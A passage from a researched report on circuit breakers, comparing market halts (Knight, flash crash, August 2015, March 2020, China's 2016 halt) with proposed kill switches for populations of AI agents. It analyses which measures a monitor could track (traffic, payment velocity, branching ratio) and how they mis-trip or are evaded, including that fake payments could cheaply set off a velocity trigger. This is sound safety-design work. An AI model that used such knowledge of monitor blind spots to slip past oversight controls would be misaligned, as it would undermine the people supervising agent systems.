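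Other provisions deal with algorithms that go wrong in use. A firm must have what the regulation calls "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately on every venue. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. After a set number of repeated executions, an automatic throttle must disable the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a throttle could have stopped Knight's server while its staff were still looking for the fault.

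The regulation also requires a firm's monitoring system to alert its staff within five seconds if the firm's algorithm trips a trading venue's circuit breaker. The staff can then look for a fault while trading is paused.

Testing has a limit that matters for AI agents, because a firm usually doesn't know how other firms' algorithms will respond to its own. The flash crash fund's algorithm might well have passed testing, since at twice the normal volume it would have sold twice as fast, as its designers intended.

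Supervisors have also applied the rules unevenly across countries, including the rules on testing and pre-trade controls (ESMA, 2026). ESMA's briefing on these areas isn't binding (law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*).

### The rule that would have opened the source code

In December 2015 the CFTC unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, for futures markets. The proposal would have required trading firms, their brokers and exchanges to run risk checks on orders before they were executed. It would also have made some firms register with the CFTC because of the way they traded, even if they held no customers' money.

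The most disputed part concerned source code. *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that firms would have had to keep a copy of all the code they used in live trading and a record of who made each important change, when and why. CFTC staff could have obtained the code without a subpoena (a formal legal demand).

The CFTC received 100 comment letters over three rounds, many of them hostile, and narrowed the proposal in 2016. In 2020 it withdrew the proposal by three votes to two. Tarbert argued that Regulation AT wrongly assumed automated trading to be riskier than other electronic trading. He said it would also have locked in a list of controls from 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than half. Another commissioner in the majority, Brian Quintenz, called the plan for access to source code "likely unconstitutional".

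Behnam and Dan Berkovitz voted against withdrawal. Berkovitz accepted that parts of the proposal may have gone too far but thought its work on identifying and controlling risks was worth keeping. Behnam complained that the majority's replacement was only three sentences long. The replacement, which doesn't distinguish automated orders from others, requires exchanges to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and to report significant disruptions.

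The withdrawal of Regulation AT doesn't show that algorithm rules fail, because the rule never took effect. But Knight's losses are a reason to doubt that reading source code would catch much. Regulation AT would not have covered Knight's stock trading, though a futures firm could make the same mistake. Knight's new code worked correctly on seven servers, so an inspector would probably have approved it. The change records might have been more useful, since they could have led someone to the untested 2005 change.

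Source code would reveal even less about an AI agent built on a language model, because most of the agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that people can't read the way they read a program's instructions.

### Are neutral rules enough for autonomous agents?

In *Agents of change*, delivered at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued that authorities must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules remain sufficient (Breeden, 2026). Those rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, she said, and people probably can't supervise every action an agent takes. She worried that agents might respond to the same event in similar ways and make a market fall worse. For now, she said, trading firms seem to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

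Breeden raised possible safeguards for study, none of which was Bank policy. She said that the Bank's simulation work with other central banks could explore building public policy objectives into the goals of trading agents, which would amount to an algorithm rule. She also asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

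The guardrail idea leaves open whether it would apply only when AI models were at fault. If so, someone would have to establish the cause within minutes, and in 2010 that took months. If not, it would closely resemble the market-wide halt that the United States already has, unless it measured something other than prices.

One simulation suggests that existing price triggers may not be enough. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded how three language models traded after reading a fake news headline, then had hundreds of simulated agents trade the same way. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run. The LULD pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. A sudden burst of selling may never hold a stock at the edge of its band for the 15 seconds needed to start a pause.

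Automatic halts and fixed loss limits prevented the crash as long as they operated outside the language model. The market access rule might not have helped, because each agent was selling shares it already held, and such sales can fall within a broker's credit and capital limits.

These results come from a simulated market in which all the agents sold at almost the same time, each selling its whole holding in one order. Real agents that run different models on different schedules would spread their sales out more. It is unclear how much real agents would differ, since many may share the same few models and news feeds.

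### Agents have no equivalent of a price

Price triggers work partly because a price sums up the state of a market in one number. Every trade in a stock produces a price in the same unit, whatever the reason for it. A sudden collapse in price is also much of the harm the trigger is meant to limit, because people sell at bad prices on the way down.

Interactions between AI agents produce no such number. The purchasing agents in the earlier example are an easy case because they all order the same part, so a monitor can add up their orders. If they also emailed suppliers, rewrote delivery schedules and paid invoices, the monitor could not combine those actions into a meaningful total.

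Counting every action doesn't solve the problem, because normal activity and a runaway loop can produce the same count. A million agent messages in a minute might come from people's agents trying to buy concert tickets when sales open, or from a few thousand agents answering each other's automatic replies. To tell these cases apart, a monitor would need to know which messages caused which others.

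Even in markets, prices miss a lot. An exchange would have learned little about the Eurodollar messages from prices, and many of Knight's stocks moved too little to stand out. Regulators could accept those gaps because brokers' order limits covered some of them. Without a price to rely on, designers of an ecosystem-level trigger will probably need to track several measures at once and depend more on limits for individual agents.

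Payments come closest to having a price, since each one is for an amount of money. A trigger based on the total value of payments could catch agents spending too fast but would miss agents deleting each other's files.

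## What happened when the market rules were used

Markets have had several very bad days since 2010, and the price triggers stopped trading promptly when they tripped. Restarting trading was harder, and in China a halt threshold set close to ordinary price swings seems to have sped up the selling.

### 24 August 2015

Share prices in Asia fell sharply before US markets opened on Monday, 24 August 2015. E-mini futures dropped 5 percent, the most CME then allowed overnight. At 9:30 a.m., SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close. It was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 and back above its opening price by 9:40. The SEC staff report *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) describes that morning, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its main findings.

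Sellers found very few buyers. In the first minutes, the quantity on offer close to the best price was more than 70 percent below normal for the largest companies and more than 90 percent below normal for exchange-traded products, most of which are funds. Trading volume in the largest companies and in most of the funds was more than five times the usual level.

A 7.8 percent fall in the S&P 500 would have triggered a market-wide halt, but the index showed a fall of only 5.2 percent. The firm that calculates it generally uses each stock's last sale on the exchange that lists it. The New York Stock Exchange opens many stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies on its list. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices, although those stocks were already trading elsewhere. If the prices for a third of an index by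 value are out of date, a true fall of 8 percent shows up as about 5.3 percent. The index stayed too high until about 9:42, when the worst of the fall was already over.

The price bands tripped on August 24, 2015, and listing exchanges declared 1,278 trading pauses, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Those products averaged about three pauses each, while 80 percent of all exchange-traded products had none. The SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the pauses to a surge in trading volume combined with a retreat by buyers. Funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, and funds whose shares changed hands often were less likely to.

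Most of the pauses interrupted a rise. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), at the fund manager BlackRock, counted 773 pauses at the upper band and 505 at the lower. The exchange NYSE Arca reopened trading through auctions that accepted a price only within narrow collars. SEC staff found that these collars slowed the rebound and may have caused more pauses, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. The auctions also left many orders unfilled, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

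An example with invented figures shows how this happens. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $94 a share, but panic selling drives its price to $70, where trading pauses. The collar lets the auction price rise by at most 3 percent, so the fund reopens at $72.10 with many buyers still waiting. A 10 percent band then limits trades to $79.31 or less. Buyers bid that much, nobody sells, and after 15 seconds the exchange pauses the fund again. The next auction can't go above $81.69 and the next band stops at $89.86, which leads to a third pause. The auction after that can reach $92.55, which puts $94 within the next band. The three pauses last 15 minutes in total, and the second and third delay the fund's return to its value.

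Many funds probably had too few traders in their auctions as well. Eric Noll, chief executive of the broker Convergex, told an SEC committee that market makers, the firms that normally offer to buy and sell, often stayed out. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, summarizes his remarks in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. ICI, the trade body for investment funds, noted that some pauses came within a minute of a reopening. It blamed exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules and did not object to the pauses themselves.

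### How the exchanges repaired the price bands

The exchanges already knew about one flaw affecting stocks that opened without a trade. Such a stock's first reference price of the day was the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. If a stock closed at $48 and opened with a bid of $20 and an offer of $50, its reference price was $35. A bid near $48 was then above the upper band, and the stock soon paused for no good reason. Since July 2016 the processor has used the previous day's closing price instead, which the SEC expected to prevent pauses unrelated to unusual volatility.

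Pauses fell sharply after the change, but part of the problem shifted to long straddle states, which have no countdown to end them. These became more common in stocks with no opening trade as pauses became rarer, according to *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017), which the SEC commissioned from the consultancy Cornerstone Research.

In November 2017 the exchanges changed how paused stocks reopen. Previously, other venues could resume trading ten minutes after a pause began, even if the listing exchange had not reopened the stock. Now they must wait for the listing exchange's auction unless its systems have failed. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) says the change was meant to reduce repeat pauses. The listing exchanges also agreed to extend an unsuccessful auction in steps, widening the permitted price range each time. In the example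 above, the fund would stay closed a little longer and then reopen once, near $94. The SEC accepted that a reopening price might be far from earlier trades, because the exchange would have reached it through an open and gradual process.

The exchanges also stopped doubling the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) reports that over 21 percent of all limit states and pauses had come in the five minutes after the bands narrowed at 9:45. Some traders had not updated their quotes in time. A group of large trading and fund firms added that the narrowing had held back the recovery on 24 August 2015, because prices had been able to fall in big steps but had to climb back in small ones.

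The exchanges told the SEC in 2018 that reopenings had been stable since the changes, including during the volatile trading of February 2018. They acknowledged that the changes had not been tested on a day like 24 August 2015.

### Price bands on ordinary days

On most days the bands matter mainly for small, thinly traded stocks. The SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) examined less than four months of 2014 in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. There were pauses in Tier 2 stocks every day, but in Tier 1 stocks, which are larger and more heavily traded, on only 18 percent of days. The 15-second countdown prevented many pauses, because most limit states ended before it ran out.

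After a pause, prices usually returned to within the bands that had applied before it. This is good evidence that buyers had briefly run out, since lasting bad news would have kept prices down, but weaker evidence that the pause brought buyers back.

Researchers disagree about whether LULD reduced the number of mistaken trades. The exchanges counted all of a stock's cancelled trades on one day as a single event, and found fewer of these events under LULD than before. Moise and Flaherty counted every cancelled trade, and found no reduction compared with the simpler single-stock circuit breakers that LULD replaced. Neither count is clearly the right one, because a hundred cancelled trades in one stock might come from a single bad order but also affect up to a hundred buyers and sellers.

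A separate SEC study found that LULD reduced extreme, short-lived price swings compared with the older circuit breakers. When the SEC made LULD permanent, it noted that this result depended on the method used.

### China's market-wide halt

China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. Its first level was a fall of 5 percent. The halt tripped on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from the business school MIT Sloan.

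A second level, at 7 percent, closed the market. A subcommittee advising the SEC later pointed to evidence that selling intensified as prices neared that level, because traders wanted to finish before the market closed. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of US exchanges and FINRA with advisers from trading and fund firms, quotes the subcommittee's view.

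Something similar had happened in the United States in October 1997. Trading first halted when the Dow had fallen 4.5 percent. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow hit the second level, which closed the market for the day. Many in the industry concluded that the two levels were too low and too close together, and suspected that the threat of an early close had added to the selling after the first halt.

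### Why people might sell before a halt

The magnet effect is the tendency of activity to speed up towards a trip level because participants expect a halt. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing modelled it mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, which Vereckey summarises. They compared the same market with and without a circuit breaker, so any difference in prices came from the breaker.

In the model, the early sellers are investors who already hold shares. They know they can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so they want to hold less stock when one starts. New buyers will take their shares only at a lower price. The lower price brings the market closer to the trip level, which makes a halt more likely and gives other holders a reason to sell.

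A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows the size of the loop. Suppose a halt comes at 7 percent, and bad news alone would push the index down by *n* percent. Investors see no risk of a halt until the index is down 5 percent. From there, the chance they assign to one rises steadily, reaching certainty at 7 percent. If a certain halt would make them demand a price 1 percent lower, the actual fall *d* is

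*d* = *n* + 1 × (*d* − 5) / 2

which works out as *d* = 2*n* − 5. News that justifies a 5.5 percent fall causes a 6 percent fall, and news that justifies 6 percent trips the halt. Between 5 and 7 percent, prices move twice as far as the news warrants. If investors demanded 2 percent instead of 1, any news that pushed the index past 5 percent would carry it straight to the halt. A longer closure would presumably make them demand more, so a level that ends trading for the day should pull harder than one that stops it for 15 minutes.

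The full model has a similar pattern. The circuit breaker lowers prices generally, and volatility rises faster and faster as the market nears the trip level. Sharp falls also become more likely than sharp rises.

To test the model, the researchers used records of E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trip level at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading became heavier, and returns tilted further towards large falls. These results match the model, and they don't depend on the handful of days when a halt happened. But the market gets close to a trip level only on days when prices have already fallen a long way, and such days tend to be volatile for other reasons, so the pattern alone can't show how much of the volatility came from fear of a halt.

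Studies of other markets also report more trading as prices near a limit. *Beyond Circuit Breakers*, by Kemler, Nasrallah and Veryzhenko, reviews such studies of Tokyo and China.

### The four halts of March 2020

The current US market-wide halt first tripped in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. It tripped four times in ten days, always at Level 1.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the day's low | S&P 500 at the close |
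|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt. On 16 March it triggered a halt one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions. Unlike in 2015, late openings didn't hide the fall.

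The MWCB Working Group found that the procedure worked. All of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Coordination with other markets worked less well. About 4,400 futures and options contracts traded at CME before its staff manually halted trading, and the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts.

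The Working Group also concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because second-to-second price changes quickly became smaller after trading resumed. Its members run the halts or trade under them, so they had a stake in the conclusion. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents exchanges and so has a similar interest, reached a similar conclusion in 2022, finding that returns steadied and selling pressure eased after the halts.

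Another study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that individual stocks' prices became more volatile immediately after reopening and that the gap between the best bid and the best offer widened. But it concludes that the halts helped, because trading volume rose and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen furthest. These findings may fit with the Working Group's, since trading can be volatile for a few minutes and calm for the rest of the day.

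Chen is more doubtful. He saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached the trip level, Vereckey reports, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The 18 March halt gives his view its strongest support. The market had been open for more than three hours and the index had fallen gradually. In the minutes before the halt, buyers and sellers in most groups of stocks were offering about as much at the best prices as they had in January.

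The Working Group also rejected the idea of a magnet effect at the 7 and 13 percent thresholds. It noted that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching 7 percent, and 12.18 percent on 16 March without reaching 13 percent. On the other three halt days, the index kept falling well past 7 percent after trading resumed.

These observations don't test the theory well. The magnet effect makes a halt more likely but not certain, so two near misses don't rule it out. Further falls after a halt are also weak evidence of why people sold before it. And on three of the four days, overnight news had already pushed prices close to the trip level when the market opened, leaving only minutes or seconds for a magnet effect to appear. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent level because the index has never come near it under the current rules.

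### The same day without the halt

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened on 18 March 2020 without the trading halt. They have to compare the day with a substitute, and each substitute has a weakness.

The simplest approach, comparing the market before and after a halt, can overstate the halt's effect. The first 15 minutes of trading are normally the most volatile part of the day, and three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening. On those days the market would probably have become calmer by 10:00 even without a halt. Extreme moments also tend to be followed by less extreme ones, whether or not anyone intervenes.

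The Working Group compared the halt days with other volatile days between 24 February and 1 May 2020 to account for how nervous investors were in general that spring. But the halts happened on the days with the worst falls, so the two sets of days weren't equivalent to begin with.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change after a halt with the change in a group that had no halt. Suppose the typical price change from one second to the next shrinks from 30 to 18 hundredths of a percent after a halt, and from 20 to 14 over the same minutes on a comparison day. The halt's estimated effect is the difference between the two declines, or 6 hundredths of a percent. This estimate is correct only if, without the halt, price changes would have shrunk by the same amount as on the comparison day. That is hard to check because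 a market-wide halt stops trading in every US stock, leaving none for comparison on the same day.

Price bands offer more comparisons, since most stocks keep trading when one pauses. A researcher could compare stocks that paused with stocks that left a limit state in its last few seconds. But a stock leaves because someone buys the remaining shares or the seller withdraws them, so demand for the stock may already differ between the two groups.

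A model avoids the problem by comparing the same market with and without a circuit breaker, as Chen and his co-authors did, but the answer then depends on how the model's investors behave. Designers of triggers for AI agents can make a similar comparison in simulation, with the advantage that they can use the real agents.

### What a designer can learn about spacing, width and reopening

**Spacing between levels.** In 1997 the two US levels were less than 3 percentage points apart, and in China they were 2 points apart. In both cases the second level closed the market, so traders who returned after the first halt were already close to a much harsher one. The first two US levels are now 7 and 13 percent, and Level 2 brings only another 15-minute halt. None of the four falls in March 2020 reached Level 2. Four cases are too few to prove that wider spacing works, but the reasoning is sound.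 A second level should leave room for prices to move after the first halt, and a large step up in severity probably needs a large gap before it.

Chen advises setting a trip level according to how much a market normally moves, so China's should have been wider than the American one. Counting past falls doesn't settle whether a level is wide enough. After the 1997 halt, SEC staff objected that the Dow had fallen by 4.5 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945. The MWCB Working Group defended the 7 percent level partly because the S&P 500 had fallen that far within a day only 16 times since 1962. That is a higher yearly rate than the one SEC staff objected to, although the counts use different indexes and periods that include different crises.

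SEC staff raised a better objection in their 1998 report on the 1997 halts. They had found little evidence of buyers running out. Chen similarly recommends looking for direct signs of disorder as well as price falls. A trigger that required both a large price fall and a collapse in the quantity on offer might have tripped on 24 August 2015 and left the market open on 18 March 2020.

Such a trigger would also make mistakes. Kemler and colleagues trained software to predict 125 single-stock halts in Paris in 2016 from detailed records of orders and trades. Their recurrent neural network, a type of model for sequences, caught about 83 percent of the extreme events but also raised a fair number of false alarms.

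Price bands need a width that suits each stock's usual trading. The SEC's consultants counted about 141 straddle states a day that lasted five minutes or more, mostly in thinly traded stocks. Over three-quarters of these states had no trades. In 24 percent, both the best bid and the best offer were outside the bands, which suggests that the bands were too narrow. Listing exchanges could pause these stocks but had never done so by late 2016, so a designer shouldn't count on an optional pause to fix a badly chosen width.

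The evidence for widening the reopening auction's price range in steps is fairly direct. In March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX did this after market-wide halts, and Nasdaq did not. Exchange-traded products without the widening ranges were more likely to pause again, both within 5 minutes and within 30 minutes of reopening. The exchanges list different products, which may explain part of the gap, but Nasdaq has since adopted the same approach.

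Traders also need a recent price. On 16 March, when most stocks had barely traded before the halt, more of them paused again after reopening than on the other three days. CME has since changed its rules so that S&P 500 futures resume ten minutes into a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, five minutes before stocks can. Stock traders can then see the futures price before they commit to a price in the auction.

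## Choosing what to measure among AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes circuit breakers that would slow or stop AI agents when a measure of risk passed a threshold. It describes a large population of agents that buy and sell services inside a controlled market, with monitored channels to the outside world. The researchers worry that such a population could gain abilities that none of its members has alone, and that a failure in one part could spread quickly. They give three examples of what to measure: a rapid rise in the frequency of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource, and the rate at which agents create new tools (programs that agents can call). For tighter limits on fast-growing abilities, they also suggest tracking how quickly an agent creates other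 agents.

The proposal gives no numerical levels, baselines or time windows, which is reasonable in a paper about a future network. A designer still has to choose all of them, and data from existing agent systems suggest that simple counts would be misleading.

A breaker that tracked the rate of tool creation would have tripped on listings generated from templates in the main catalogue of x402. This payment protocol lets an agent buy data or computing from a website and pay with a stablecoin, a digital token worth one dollar, on a public blockchain. In June 2026 the catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, one of two blockchains studied. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced these listings to only 811 recipients of money. Two sites that used templates accounted for 77 percent of the catalogue and had earned about $2,234 in total. Counting recipients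 instead of listings would remove most of the duplicates, and requiring a minimum income would narrow the count further. Of the 811 recipients, 624 had received at least one payment, which might have been a single test, but only 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

A breaker based on resource shares could trip when nothing is wrong, because heavy concentration can be normal. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. The top 10 percent of its agents received nearly half of all interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). Payments on x402 are far more concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything, is above 0.98 for payers, recipients and value. A fixed limit on any group's share might trip immediately, so a designer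 would have to look for sudden changes instead.

The designer would also need to know which agents form a group. Shared funding is a natural clue, but Ling and colleagues point out that a company holding wallets for thousands of unrelated customers may fund all those wallets from one account.

### Agent traffic

Agent traffic is the number of requests and messages that agents send in a given time. A monitor can count them each minute and divide the count by a baseline, such as the average for the same minute of the week over the past month. If the baseline for the minute after 9:00 on a Monday is 40,000 and agents send 120,000 this Monday, the signal is 3.

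A signal based on traffic volume would catch overload. Agents might retry a failed request thousands of times, or answer each other's automatic replies, until a shared service slows down for everyone. The closest market precedent is the 2019 surge of messages in Eurodollar futures.

Choosing a baseline is difficult because agent traffic is growing so fast. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) put the growth in all AI-driven traffic at 187 percent in a year. The company sells bot-detection tools, and it drew on more than a quadrillion online interactions. Traffic from agents that act on websites, such as by clicking links and filling in forms, grew by 7,851 percent, as Fortune (2026) reported from the same research. At a steady pace, that roughly eightyfold increase means traffic doubles about every two months, so a trigger set in January at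 ten times that month's traffic would trip on ordinary growth by mid-July.

The exchanges made the same mistake when they set market-wide halts at a fixed number of Dow points. Updating the baseline every week mostly avoids it, because even eightyfold annual growth is only about 9 percent a week.

Such fast growth is possible partly because agent traffic started from a small base. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, summarizing the HUMAN figures, noted that agents were still a tiny percentage of total traffic.

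Larger published figures mostly count bot traffic. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that "agent traffic" has crossed a threshold, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human, but that figure covers every kind of bot. Many are crawlers, which collect web pages and never deal with another agent. Of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify in June 2026, 52 percent were for AI training. IBM's *The web's top user?* gives Cloudflare's live figure as 57.6 percent of web requests and notes that experts on IBM's podcast warned against reading too much into such numbers. Akamai, which also runs a large network, has seen AI bot traffic rise by more than 300 percent since it began tracking it. None of these figures measures messages between agents, so a designer would have to build a baseline from private logs.

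A new product or a deadline can raise traffic harmlessly, as the concert ticket sale did in the earlier example. Edwards (2026), writing for HUMAN Security, observes that automated traffic that might once have raised alarms is becoming common.

Traffic may also rise because more agents become active, even if each active agent sends no more than before. Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found only about 185,000 that posted or commented. If another 185,000 accounts became active and behaved like the rest, total traffic and traffic per registered agent would both double, while traffic per active agent would stay the same. A monitor that reports both total traffic and the number of active senders can distinguish an increase in active agents from an increase in activity per agent.

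Timers could also cause false alarms, because many agents run on a schedule and traffic would jump if they all woke on the hour. Commentators described Moltbook's agents as checking in about every four hours. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, tested whether the agents acted at the same point in that cycle and found almost no alignment, 0.03 on a scale where 1 would mean they all did. Timers on other platforms may be less spread out, but comparing traffic with a baseline for the same minute of the week would account for any regular spikes.

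Traffic volume doesn't show what the agents are doing. If a thousand agents each delete one important file, the monitor may record only a thousand extra requests, too few to stand out on a busy network.

Trouble can also reduce traffic. Agents that are all waiting for each other's answers send no messages. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month, found that early hostile posts led to more conflict in the replies, but that agents rarely escalated a quarrel and tended to withdraw. A trigger that responds only to increases in traffic would miss both cases. The market-wide halt can ignore rises in the index because regulators decided that only falls were dangerous, but designers of agent triggers have no such reason to monitor only one direction.

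### Transaction velocity

Transaction velocity is the number or value of transactions between agents in a given time, and how fast that figure is changing. Suppose a payment network handles 300 agent payments in one minute, then 330, 400 and 560 in the next three. The increases are 10, 21 and 40 percent, so growth is speeding up. A trigger set at 900 payments a minute would not have tripped yet, but one based on growth might have.

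But growth is a noisier measure. If 300 independent payments arrive in a typical minute, chance alone often moves the count by about 8 percent from one minute to the next. The 10 percent rise is therefore almost no evidence of a real change, while the 40 percent rise almost certainly reflects one.

A trigger on velocity, the rate at which agents spend money, would catch cases such as purchasing agents that copy each other's orders or a thief's agents that empty many accounts at once.

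The x402 data show that a payment count can be a poor measure of real demand. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. The payments averaged 32 cents each, at a rate of about 340 a minute. The researchers sorted every payment by whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own circle.

- In 21.2 percent of payments, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet, or the money only circulated within a closed group. The researchers call these fictitious.
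- In 63.8 percent, the two wallets belonged to one linked cluster, identified by a shared funder or by improbably similar addresses. Some of these may be a company's ordinary internal bookkeeping.
- The other 15 percent reached a recipient outside any cluster that the researchers could identify. They don't claim that these payments were genuine.

The largest swings in activity came mostly from operators switching their own payment campaigns on and off, so a velocity trigger on this network would have tripped mainly on those campaigns. Measuring dollars instead of the number of payments wouldn't have helped, because fictitious payments made up 54 percent of the value.

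Fake payments are hard to filter out because genuine agents behave in the ways that usually expose fakes. Investigators of sham trading look for accounts with a common funder that trade identical amounts at regular intervals. An honest agent may pay the same tenth of a cent for every request, around the clock, from a wallet that its provider tops up along with thousands of others. Online shops have a similar problem. PPC Land reports that agents buying for real customers look mechanically the same as the automated attacks that security teams have learned to block.

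Ling and colleagues settled on checking whether money leaves the group, a test that still works. An honest seller has no reason to send its income back to the account that funded its buyers. The test works well in a study done afterwards, but a live monitor can't identify a closed loop until the money has gone round it, and the surge may be over by then.

A simpler, related test might work live. In the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders traded about seventy times as many contracts as they sold on net. A monitor could likewise divide the total value of payments by the net amount transferred. If two agents each pay the other $10 fifty times, they move $1,000 in total and nothing on net. In a ticket sale, money flows only from buyers to the seller, so the ratio stays near 1 however many people are buying. The measure would also flag agents that buy and sell all day as a business, so it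 would need its own baseline.

The definition of an agent payment matters just as much. Ling and colleagues counted only payments submitted by known facilitators, the intermediaries that put x402 payments on the blockchain and cover the network fee. Without that filter, the number of payments rises by less than 3 percent, but their value rises from $44 million to $772 million. A trigger based on the unfiltered value would respond mostly to the 3.6 million added payments, which may have nothing to do with AI agents.

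A velocity trigger that counts transactions also misses a single enormous payment, and any velocity trigger misses harm that involves no payment. Fees on x402 are so low that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583, which makes such a trigger cheap to set off on purpose.

### The branching ratio

Traffic and velocity measure how much agents are doing. A feedback signature is a statistical sign that agents' actions are setting off further actions by other agents. The main one is the branching ratio, η, the average number of further actions that one action directly sets off.

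Suppose people and timers start μ actions a minute, without any prompting from other agents. Those actions set off μ × η more, which set off μ × η² more, and so on. If η is below 1, the total settles at

μ + μη + μη² + … = μ / (1 − η)

With 100 spontaneous actions a minute, the steady rate is 200 actions a minute at η = 0.5, 1,000 at 0.9 and 2,000 at 0.95. The ratio η is also the share of all actions that are reactions, so 900 of the 1,000 actions are reactions when η = 0.9.

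The formula explains why a system can seem stable until shortly before it fails. Raising η from 0.5 to 0.55 adds only 22 actions a minute, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 1,000. A software update that makes agents slightly more likely to forward a message could cause either increase, depending on the starting value of η. When η is 1 or more, there is no steady rate, and a cascade can grow without limit.

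The ratio does not measure speed, so a designer also needs to know how quickly agents respond. At η = 1.1, each round of reactions is 10 percent larger than the last, so activity doubles in about seven rounds. That takes 15 seconds if agents respond within two seconds, and a week if they respond once a day.

The main advantage of the branching ratio is that it stays low during a ticket sale, when traffic rises sharply but each purchase request comes from a person. In the purchasing loop, where each company's agent orders a share of what the others just bought, the ratio is high from the start, so a monitor could detect the loop while total orders are still small.

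Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive the same formula for a population of AI agents. They extend it to agents of different kinds by replacing the single number η with a table that gives, for every pair of agents, how many actions by one result from a single action by the other. The population is stable if the table's spectral radius, a number that summarizes the whole table, is below 1. Dividing the population into isolated groups lowers the spectral radius. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives only their own views.

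An invented example shows why the whole table matters. Suppose each request from a buyer's agent leads suppliers' agents to send 2 quotes, each quote leads buyers' agents to send an average of 0.6 further requests, and agents never react to others on their own side. Then 100 requests produce 200 quotes, which produce 120 requests, so the cascade grows by a fifth on every round trip. A monitor that logs only requests might still report a ratio of 0, because no request directly causes another. Measuring the whole table requires records from both sides, and it's possible that no one holds them all.

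### Counting reactions directly

If each action's record identifies the action that prompted it, the monitor can calculate the ratio by dividing the number of prompted actions by the total number of actions.

Every comment on Moltbook names the post or comment it replies to, so a branching ratio can be calculated for conversations. Eziz reports 119,677 posts and 223,317 comments for roughly the first week. If posts are treated as spontaneous and comments as reactions, the branching ratio is 223,317 / 342,994, or about 0.65.

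That average doesn't show how the conversations were structured. Moltbook's posts drew plenty of comments, but most comments never received a reply, and most threads were a post with one layer of comments beneath it. The replies that did come usually arrived within seconds. Threads from Reddit, where people write most of the posts, ran much deeper. A cascade on Moltbook would therefore normally have ended after a step or two.

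An average can also make a safe system look dangerous. Suppose a customer's request starts a workflow of exactly 20 steps, in which each agent hands its result to the next. Of the 20 actions, 19 are reactions, so the ratio is 0.95. The formula gives the correct total, 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, but the system isn't close to running away, because the workflow always stops at step 20.

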